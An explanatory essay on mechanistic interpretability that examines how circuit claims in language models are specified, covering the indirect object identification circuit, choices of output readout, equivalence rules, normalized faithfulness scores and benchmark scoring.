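# Choosing What a Circuit Explanation Is About Before Proving It

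## What a circuit explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their activations and weights, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, a claim that a particular small part of a network produces some behaviour, such as continuing a sentence with the right name or closing a quotation mark. Researchers mostly support these explanations with experiments on sample inputs, but some work from 2026 proves mathematical statements about circuits. A proof needs an exact statement, and an ordinary circuit explanation leaves most of the details of such a statement unspecified.

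### From a prompt to logits

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and predicts what comes next. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each component of the model reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. In a model with twelve layers the stream therefore ends as a sum:

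h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

Here h₀ is the starting vector for the token and its position, and a and m are the contributions of the two kinds of component in each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive view as central, because it lets a researcher ask what any single component contributed. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, makes the separation approximate.)

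The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. It compares the query with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. It then adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at the query's position. A head "attends to" a word when it gives the word's position a large weight. The m terms come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time and transform what the stream holds there.

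After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the stream at the final position with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each result is that token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second.

The most common model in this literature is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and twelve layers of twelve heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLPs can serve as the nodes of a graph. Every component reads a stream to which earlier components have added, so each node has an edge from every node that wrote to the stream before it. The edges represent possible flows of information. Researchers choose what to treat as a node. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew the graphs of five newer models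 in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of such a graph that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. It cannot run alone, since its components need input from the rest of the model. To see what it computes, researchers run the whole model on a prompt and ablate the activations outside the circuit, which means replacing them with zero, their average over a set of prompts, or their values on a different prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) writes a circuit's output as a function of both the input and these replacement values, so changing the values changes the function that the subgraph computes on the input.

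Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated measure. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The reverse test ablates only the circuit to check whether it is necessary. Neither test shows that the circuit is specific to that behaviour. Across six tasks, Li and Subramani found that, for circuits of heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points.

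### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) called it the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers were still using its task in 2026, although the work is old for this field and the model was already small in 2022.

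The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from lists of 20 common words, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a logit 3.56 higher on average than the subject, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, although its probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI, so either its prompts or its rule for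 counting a success must differ.

For ablation, the researchers built a second set of prompts on the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". No name in these corrupted prompts is the right answer. The researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over these prompts, taken within each template. The averages keep what the prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, and lose the information that one name has occurred twice. Averages over IOI prompts would have kept that information, since a name repeats in every one.

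Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The counts below include three heads with blurred attention patterns, which the team labelled "fuzzy".

| Class of head | Number | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
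| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last position, turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

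The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits. On an IOI prompt, they replaced a single head's output along a chosen path with its output on the matching three-name prompt, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three late heads had the largest direct effect. Two measurements support the label "name mover" for these heads. They gave the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, and when the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, each head placed that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then repeated the search one stage back to find the heads that influenced the name movers, and continued in this way to the start of the circuit.

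With the other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which Wang and colleagues reported as 87% of the model's performance. This is weaker evidence for the circuit than it may seem. The researchers left every MLP running, though ablating all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only together with the MLPs. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, scored about as well. When the researchers searched for heads to remove from both the circuit and the model, they found sets whose removal widened the gap between the two logit differences to as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. They reported all of these results themselves, as gaps in their understanding.

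### From a sentence to a theorem

A simpler behaviour makes it easier to see what a proof would require. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. Saying that this circuit "closes quotation marks" omits a qualification, since the researchers expressed confidence in the mechanism "on our task distribution".

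Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives the form of a theorem about such a circuit:

for every prompt x in D, d(C, x) = P(x)

D is the declared domain, an exact set of prompts. C is the circuit, with every edge outside it set to zero. The candidate-token set here contains the single and double closing marks, and d(C, x) is the one with the higher logit when the circuit runs on x. P is a reference program, a short symbolic rule such as "return the type of the mark that is still open".

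Turning the sentence into a theorem of this kind requires five choices, which together form the specification of the claim.

1. Which object is the claim about? It may be the trained model as it stands, a circuit extracted from that model, or a model that somebody has modified, perhaps to make a proof feasible.
2. Which inputs count? In experiments a task distribution, a set of inputs with their frequencies, stands for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the task itself is a human concept with no formal specification. A proof covers every member of its declared domain and nothing outside it.
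3. Which outputs does the claim read? A model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Most claims use an output projection, a part or summary of those logits, such as the choice between two names.
4. Which ablation applies? The claim has to state which activations change, at which token positions, and to what values. Miller and colleagues found the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit highly sensitive to these details.
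5. What counts as the same? Two outputs may agree in their preferred token, in their logits to within some tolerance, or only on average over many prompts. A stricter claim may also require the same internal steps.

The theorem compares a circuit with a program, whereas the usual experiment compares a circuit with the model that contains it, as the 87% score does for the IOI circuit. Somani writes the comparison with the model separately, as d(C, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D, where M is the full model. Neither statement implies the other. Suppose the model closes some double-quoted string with a single quote. A circuit that makes the same mistake agrees with the model but not the program, while a circuit that closes the string correctly agrees with the program but not the model. If both statements hold, the model also follows the program throughout D, but this only describes which tokens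 the model chooses, and other parts of the model might produce the same choices without the circuit.

### What a solver does

A solver is a program that determines whether logical statements of this sort are true. Its input is the circuit, written as a system of equations, and the negation of the desired property. It searches for a prompt in D on which the circuit and the reference program disagree. If it finds one, it returns that prompt as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every prompt in D.

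A toy circuit computes 2a − 1 − 1.5c, where a is 1 if the open quotation mark is double and 0 if it is single, and c is the number of apostrophes since that mark. It chooses the double mark when the result is positive. On prompts without apostrophes, the result is 1 or −1, so the choice always matches the open mark and the solver reports a proof. If the domain also includes prompts with one apostrophe, a double-quoted string containing "don't" gives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the circuit chooses the single mark and the solver returns this case as a counterexample. The circuit is the same in both cases, and each solver result is correct for its domain.

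A computer can check a short list of prompts by trying each one. Solvers are more useful when the domain is continuous and so contains infinitely many points. Hadad and colleagues, working with image models, ask whether a circuit's logits stay within a fixed distance of the full model's at every point in a region around each chosen image. If the network is piecewise linear, meaning that each of its operations splits into cases that are each linear, a solver can decide such questions exactly. For other networks, and often for piecewise linear ones to save time, it instead computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true output. If those bounds are too loose, the solver may fail to prove a true statement.

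A sound solver never certifies a false statement, but its guarantee covers only the statement it was given. The theorem above could hold even if the intact model usually continued with some third token, did the work with components that the ablation had set to zero, or failed on prompts outside D. It therefore doesn't show that the trained model closes quotation marks in ordinary text, or that it uses this circuit to do so, though a reader may well assume both. The theorem can also be worthless if D is too small. For example, if D contains a single prompt whose open mark is double, a circuit that always answers "double" passes. Somani, whose own verified quote-closing circuit belongs to a modified model, insists that the domain, the candidate tokens and the ablation are all part of the claim.

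The difficulty arises before the proof, when a researcher chooses which exact statement will stand for "this circuit closes quotation marks", and is not a defect in the proof itself. The question is how to choose that statement well, and what we can conclude about the mechanism in the trained model from proving it.

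## Which part of the output the claim is about

The output projection, the part or summary of a model's logits that a circuit claim is about, is often just a choice among a few tokens. Somani defines this choice as follows. If T is the candidate-token set and F_t(x) is the logit that F, a model or a circuit, gives to token t on prompt x, the projected decision is

d_T(F, x) = the token t in T with the largest F_t(x)

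Every prompt has a projected decision, including prompts that the model would continue with a token outside T.

### Six readings of the same logits

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens: the single quote, the double quote and "the". On one prompt, the full model gives them the logits 5, 3 and 6, and a circuit gives them 2, 1 and 0. Researchers could read these numbers in at least six ways.

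| Readout | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the single quote | 5 | 2 |
| Logit difference, single minus double | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of the single quote | 25.9% | 66.5% |
| Projected decision, T = {single, double} | single | single |
| Top token | "the" | single |
| Whole distribution | 25.9%, 3.5%, 70.5% | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

The model and the circuit agree within T, but their top tokens overall differ, so they would continue the text differently. Whether the circuit favours the single quote more strongly than the model does depends on the readout. The single quote's logit and its lead over the double quote are both smaller in the circuit, but its probability is much higher because the circuit has lost whatever made "the" likely.

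So agreement within T does not imply agreement on the top token. The reverse implication also fails, because a second circuit with logits 3, 5 and 6 has the same top token as the model, "the", but chooses the double quote within T. Both failures occur only when the model or the circuit has a top token outside T. If they share a top token in T, that token also has the largest logit within T, so their projected decisions agree. Equal distributions over the whole vocabulary guarantee both kinds of agreement (ties aside), since probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant, which does not change their order.

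Adding tokens to T doesn't always make a claim stronger. The second circuit agrees with the model when T contains all three tokens but disagrees when T contains only the two quotes.

### What each readout leaves out

Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, but it raises the measured value of any single logit by 1. Measuring a single logit can therefore make a component look important when it merely raises many tokens' logits at once.

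The logit difference cancels anything added equally to both tokens' logits. If u_A and u_B are the model's stored vectors for the two tokens, and h is the final residual stream, the difference is (u_A − u_B)·h, apart from the last rescaling. In GPT-2 small, h has 768 entries, but the difference depends on only one direction, u_A − u_B. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally adds nothing in that direction, so the logit difference misses it entirely, even if the head makes both names much more likely than "the". The logit difference is convenient for studying components that favour one name, because the residual stream is a sum and each component adds its own amount to the difference. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it a more natural unit than probability.

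They also warn that a logit difference can rise because the right answer gains or because the wrong one loses. Suppose that on a corrupted prompt the model gives "John" a logit of 4 and "Mary", the right answer to the original prompt, a logit of 1. A researcher inserts an activation from the original prompt, which damages the model so badly that both logits fall to 0. The difference in favour of "Mary" rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a partial recovery.

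The probability of the right answer depends on the logits of all tokens, but it responds unevenly to changes in them. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The probability of the right answer also rises when a component favours all names equally. Log probability responds more evenly, but it barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain.

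The top token changes only when another token's logit overtakes its own. If ten heads each contribute a little, this readout may attribute the whole effect to the head that tips the result, or attribute nothing to any of them, so it is a poor guide when searching for components. It is more useful for checking a finished circuit, when the researcher may want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

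The whole distribution covers the model's full prediction for the next token, so it also includes differences unrelated to the task. Researchers usually compare distributions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much they differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values for one small model, Pythia-160M, because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. The distribution also covers only one token. When an answer such as a country's name spans several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first, which cannot distinguish two names that start with the same token.

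### How the logit difference became the usual choice

Early circuit studies used different readouts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the choice mattered. They ran models on corrupted prompts, restored one component's activation from the clean prompt, and measured how far this moved the output back toward the original answer. For IOI, they used 500 prompts, replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the corrupted versions, and counted a head of GPT-2 small as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

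The researchers detected both of the circuit's negative name movers using the logit difference or the KL divergence, but only one using probability. After the corruption, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, and restoring the missed head lowered the probability by only 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither head with it, but they could still detect them with the logit difference.

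In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda asked GPT-2 XL, a larger model, for facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is located. They added random noise to the words naming the subject, then restored MLP activations at different token positions. The effects at the subject's last token were 1.74 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times as large when measured by logit difference. Which position looked more important therefore depended on the readout.

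They recommended the logit difference and advised against probability, partly because they thought a head that boosts every name should not count as part of the IOI circuit. Whether to count such a head depends on what we decide the task is, which no measurement could have settled.

Benchmarks have mostly followed the recommendation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, bases both of its circuit scores on the logit difference, but notes that "like the counterfactual input, the metric defines the task". In its example, if a corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) kept the same readout for a public competition. In November 2026, *Beyond Patching* still called a statistic built from logit differences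 "canonical" for this kind of analysis. Some recent work adds a second readout. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) checks whether the right token outranks a fixed list of alternatives and also compares the whole distributions, arguing that accuracy alone cannot show that a circuit reproduces the model's output.

### How often the top token falls outside the set

Mueller and colleagues scored the same models both by their top token in the whole vocabulary and by their top choice among the listed answers. The multiple-choice prompts in their benchmark describe an object, then ask for its colour and give four lettered options.

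| Model | IOI, whole vocabulary | IOI, listed names | Multiple choice, whole vocabulary | Multiple choice, four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 100% | 6% | 30% |

Llama always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so on the 29% of IOI prompts that it fails by the stricter count, its top token must be neither name. This is possible because "gave a drink to" can continue with "the" or "his". The same difference in scoring probably accounts for much of the gap between the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-2 small and the 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

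The choice of readout can determine whether a model counts as able to do a task. Arad and colleagues say the benchmark includes only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. One of these pairs is Llama on IOI, which reaches 75% only when the listed names are the only candidate answers.

### Why this token rather than that one

Researchers use a logit difference to answer a question of the form "why A rather than B?", which philosophers studied long before language models. van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, a contrast class (the alternatives, including the topic itself) and a relation that determines what counts as a relevant answer. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which is ambiguous without a stated contrast. The contrast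 may be "rather than throwing it away", and other contrasts would call for other answers. In a circuit claim, the candidate-token set serves as the contrast class.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks what makes a cause explain why one thing happened rather than a given alternative, or foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another country with a drought did not. A lack of food reserves may explain that. Lipton proposes that the explanation must cite a cause of the event for which the foil has no counterpart. If Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why Johnson beat a rival who took none, but not why Johnson beat one who also took them.

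A head that raises the logits of both names equally is like steroids that both runners took. It helps explain why the model produces a name rather than "the", but not why it produces "Mary" rather than "John", so it belongs only in the first explanation. Lipton admits that the proposal works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Logits suit it unusually well because a single run gives a head's direct contributions to both tokens.

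In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) applied Lipton's idea to prompts by measuring how each word affects the difference between the model's outputs for two possible next tokens. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the word "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". When they explained "barking" without comparing it to another token, the method usually picked out the word just before it, "from", which shows little more than that the verb must end in "-ing".

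Philosophers disagree about how much explanations depend on contrast. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives a case in which "because he was hungry" seems true as a reason why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back, but false as a reason why he ate it rather than the pear. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the view that an explanation's truth depends on a contrast that context selects. Researchers can avoid this dispute by stating the contrast in the circuit claim, so that context doesn't have to supply it.

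### Whether two candidates make the task too easy

Restricting the choice to two tokens removes much of what a language model has to do. In IOI, the model must first determine that a name comes next, which a comparison between two names doesn't test. A circuit that always gives the same answer is right on half of any balanced set of two-way questions. A forced choice can also make a model's score much higher. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 small's top token was the right letter only 6% of the time, but it scored 30% when the choice was limited to the four letters, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. A critic can fairly object that "this circuit performs IOI" claims more than a comparison of two logits could support.

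The narrow question is often the one worth asking. Many kinds of sentence call for a name, and a circuit that included everything involved in predicting a name would obscure the part that distinguishes Mary from John. A question with only two answers can still be hard if the circuit must be right on every prompt. The small circuits that Somani extracted for such questions repeatedly failed on a few prompts that had not been used to find them.

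This defence holds only if the claim is as narrow as the question. Somani explicitly does not claim equivalence over the full vocabulary. A proof about T supports a claim such as "when the choice is restricted to the two closing marks, the circuit picks the type that is still open", but not the broader claim "the circuit closes quotation marks".

A researcher can check how much the restriction matters by counting the prompts in the domain on which the full model's top token belongs to T. On those prompts, the model's projected decision is also the token it would write if it always took the most probable one. On the rest, the claim is about how the model ranks two tokens it would not write. If the model's top token belongs to T on every prompt in the domain, and the circuit provably matches the model's projected decisions on all of them, then the circuit's choice within T is always the token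 the model would write. The circuit's own top token could still lie outside T, so a claim that the circuit alone would write the right mark needs the same check on the circuit.

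## When two outputs count as the same

Ablating part of a network changes the inputs to the rest, so a circuit's logits almost never exactly equal the full model's. Claiming that the two behave alike therefore requires an equivalence notion, a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Some rules require the circuit and the model to make the same choice on every prompt, while others require only that their averages over many prompts match. A circuit can satisfy one rule and badly fail another.

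### Decisions, distances and divergences

One rule, which Somani uses to compare a circuit C with the full model M, requires equal decisions throughout the declared domain D:

d_T(C, x) = d_T(M, x) for every x in D

Another rule lets each logit differ by at most a tolerance δ:

|C_t(x) − M_t(x)| ≤ δ for every t in T and every x in D

Hadad and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for image models. Researchers can also compare probabilities. If p_M(t) and p_C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t on a prompt, the KL divergence from model to circuit is

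KL(M ‖ C) = the sum over t of p_M(t) × ln(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

Its unit is the nat, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers usually average it over prompts.

In the three-token example, the model's logits for the single quote, the double quote and "the" were 5, 3 and 6, and the circuit's were 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | All three tokens | The two quotes only |
|---|---|---|
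| Decision | different | same |
| Largest logit gap | 6 | 3 |
| KL divergence, model to circuit | 1.14 nats | 0.07 nats |

The circuit's logit difference between the quotes is 1, half of the model's 2. If only the quotes are candidates, both choose the single quote, but the model gives it 88% and the circuit gives it 73%. The large divergence between their full predictions comes from "the", which is the model's top token and the circuit's least likely one.

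The logit gap has the same problem as a single logit. Adding 4 to each of the circuit's logits lowers the largest gap from 6 to 2 without changing any probability. A tolerance on the logit difference avoids this.

A small enough tolerance guarantees equal decisions. If every candidate's logit moves by at most δ, the model's preferred token loses at most δ and its closest rival gains at most δ, so the preferred token stays ahead if its lead is more than 2δ. In the example the lead is 2, so the guarantee holds only if δ is below 1. The actual δ is 3, but the decisions still agree. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal decisions by itself. If the model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two tokens and the circuit splits it 49 to 51, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but their decisions differ.

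### Chains of approximations

Equality of decisions is an equivalence relation, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties. It is therefore transitive, so if a circuit agrees with the model on all of D, and a smaller circuit agrees with the first one on all of D, then the smaller circuit also agrees with the model on all of D. A researcher can therefore simplify a circuit in stages, prove each stage separately, and combine the proofs.

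Agreement within δ is not transitive. With δ = 0.5, logit differences of 0 and 0.4 count as the same, and so do 0.4 and 0.8, but 0 and 0.8 do not. If each of n stages changes the logit difference by at most δ, the total change is only guaranteed to be at most nδ. Agreement on most prompts also weakens across stages, since two stages that each preserve 99% of decisions guarantee only 98% overall. KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example it is 1.14 nats from model to circuit and 0.92 from circuit to model, so any claim that uses it has to include the direction.

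The rule is transitive, but it ignores the size of the logit difference. Differences of 0.01 and 10 count as the same, while 0.01 and −0.01 count as different. A circuit could therefore be proved to make the same decisions as the model even if it gives the right mark only a slightly higher logit wherever the model gives that mark a probability near 1.

### The normalized faithfulness score

Most experiments use neither an exact rule nor a tolerance. They report how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers:

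f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance measure, usually the average logit difference, G is the whole graph (the full model), and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means its average performance equals the model's. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is this score with m(∅) taken as 0.

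If the empty circuit in the three-token example has a logit difference of 0, the circuit being tested scores f = (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 50%. If the empty circuit has a logit difference of −2, the tested circuit scores (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 75%. The baseline can matter a great deal in practice. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the full-model and empty-circuit values for GPT-2 small on several tasks. From these we can calculate the score of a circuit that favors neither answer, with a logit difference of 0.

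| Task | Full model | Empty circuit | Score with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −1% |
| Country of a capital city | 6.12 | −6.72 | 52% |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 79% |

In the gender-bias task, the prompt is a phrase such as "The nurse said that", and m is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun, here "she", minus the logit of the other pronoun. The activations for the ablation come from a prompt about a man, so the empty circuit gives "he" a much higher logit than "she". A circuit that only brings the two logits level therefore recovers most of the distance between the empty circuit's m and the model's. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that scored at least 85%, which on this task requires a logit difference of about 0.27, less than a third of the model's.

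The score has no upper or lower limit. It exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in IOI. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty one. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1 8B and tested it on a different task, recalling which object is in which box, where it scored −0.17. The score is also unreliable when the full model barely outperforms the empty circuit. If m(G) is 0.1 and m(∅) is 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 1 scores 10. If the full model does worse than the empty circuit, the denominator is negative and better circuits get lower scores. The software that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* marks the score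 as invalid in both cases.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a score of 1 as "identical behavior", which is too strong. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and −2, and the circuit's are −2 and 4. Both average 1, so f = 1, although the circuit makes the opposite choice on each prompt.

### The order of averaging

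The formula also doesn't specify whether to average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 2 and 2, and the empty circuit's are both 0.

- Ratio of means: (2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 80%
- Mean of ratios: (2/4 + 2/1) / 2 = 125%

The circuit falls short of the model by the ratio of means but outperforms it by the mean of ratios. The ratio of means weights each prompt by the model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts four times as much as the second. The mean of ratios weights the prompts equally, so a prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio of means would be 98% and the mean of ratios 1,025%.

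On the same benchmark, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of means, and *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing also changes the score of the IOI circuit.

With either order, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Preventing this requires measuring the distance on each prompt before averaging. In the example, the distances are 2 and 1, so the circuit is off by 1.5 logits on average, compared with an average model difference of 2.5. Both percentages make the match look much better than it is.

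### Matching the model, doing the task, following a program

"The circuit works" can mean that it matches the model, does the task well, or follows a reference program. These standards give different results when the model makes mistakes, because a circuit that avoids those mistakes does the task better but describes the model less accurately.

Following a program is a separate target because the program need not describe correct behaviour. On every prompt, the toy circuit that computes 2a − 1 − 1.5c follows a simple program that chooses the double mark only if the open mark is double and no apostrophe has come after it. The circuit therefore closes every double-quoted string containing an apostrophe with the wrong mark. A researcher trying to explain an error may want exactly this kind of program.

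The normalized score can serve either of the first two aims, depending on how one reads it. Treating higher scores as better rewards performance, while treating scores near 1 as better rewards closeness to the model, at least on average. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, has a score for each reading. Both cover a series of circuits of increasing size, where C_k keeps a proportion k of the graph's edges:

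CPR = the integral of f(C_k) over k from 0 to 1

CMD = the integral of |1 − f(C_k)| over k from 0 to 1

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), while 0 is best for the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). If f is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, just as it would be if the circuits matched the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD averages over prompts before measuring the distance from 1, so opposite errors on different prompts still cancel.

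### What the benchmark currently rewards

In the benchmark's 2025 competition, different entries led on the two scores, and Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method seemed to depend on the score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, an entry that combined several circuit-finding methods had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These results must come from different circuits, because CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43. One method can produce both results if it selects components differently for each score. Hanna and colleagues point out that keeping the components with the highest positive scores gives better performance but discards those that matter because they work against the right answer. Ranking components by the absolute size of their scores keeps them.

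The gap has since widened. In September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method uses gradient descent to learn an ordering of the components, so that a circuit made of the top components does well at any size. For the benchmark, they trained it to maximize the logit difference. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so an average of 5.6 means that these circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the model does. The method succeeds at finding components that promote the right answer, but the score is poor evidence that the circuits show how the model behaves, because the model also contains the components that reduce this difference.

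Arora and colleagues themselves name two flaws in CPR. Very high values at some sizes can hide values below 1 at others, and large circuits dominate the total. Seven of the ten sizes at which the benchmark measures f are at or below 10% of the graph, but together they cover only a tenth of the area. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25 because f must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the graph to all of it. Arora and colleagues therefore added a score that measures the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and that gives more weight to small circuits. The added score doesn't reward overshooting, but it still compares the circuit's output with the right answer rather than with the model's choice.

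The ranking changes when the score is closeness to the model (CMD). Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a single untuned run of their method with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, using the benchmark's public test set, and their method had the better CMD. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had reported the best CMD on three of the benchmark's five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the methods that Mueller and colleagues had first tested. A claim that a method finds the best circuits on this benchmark means little unless the score is specified.

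### Similar circuits with different outputs

Before faithfulness became the usual test, researchers often judged a new circuit by its overlap with a known one, meaning the number of nodes or edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap could substitute for faithfulness. For each of eight tasks, three of them variants of the same task, they found the smallest circuit in GPT-2 small that scored at least 85%, then ran each circuit on the other seven tasks.

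Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.87 for nodes and 0.86 for edges. Much of that correlation comes from circuits that share almost nothing and rarely work on each other's tasks. The relation fails at moderate overlap. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

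A single edge can matter more than hundreds of others. On a subject-verb agreement task, circuits from one fast approximate method did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP. Without that edge, many of the selected heads received no input from within the circuit. At 100 and 200 edges, removing these disconnected parts left nothing.

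Later results support the warning. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of circuits found on different variants of the same task. The median edge overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked on each other's variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did, so overlap could not be used to distinguish the first two cases. Comparing outputs also cannot show whether circuits with equal outputs take the same internal steps.

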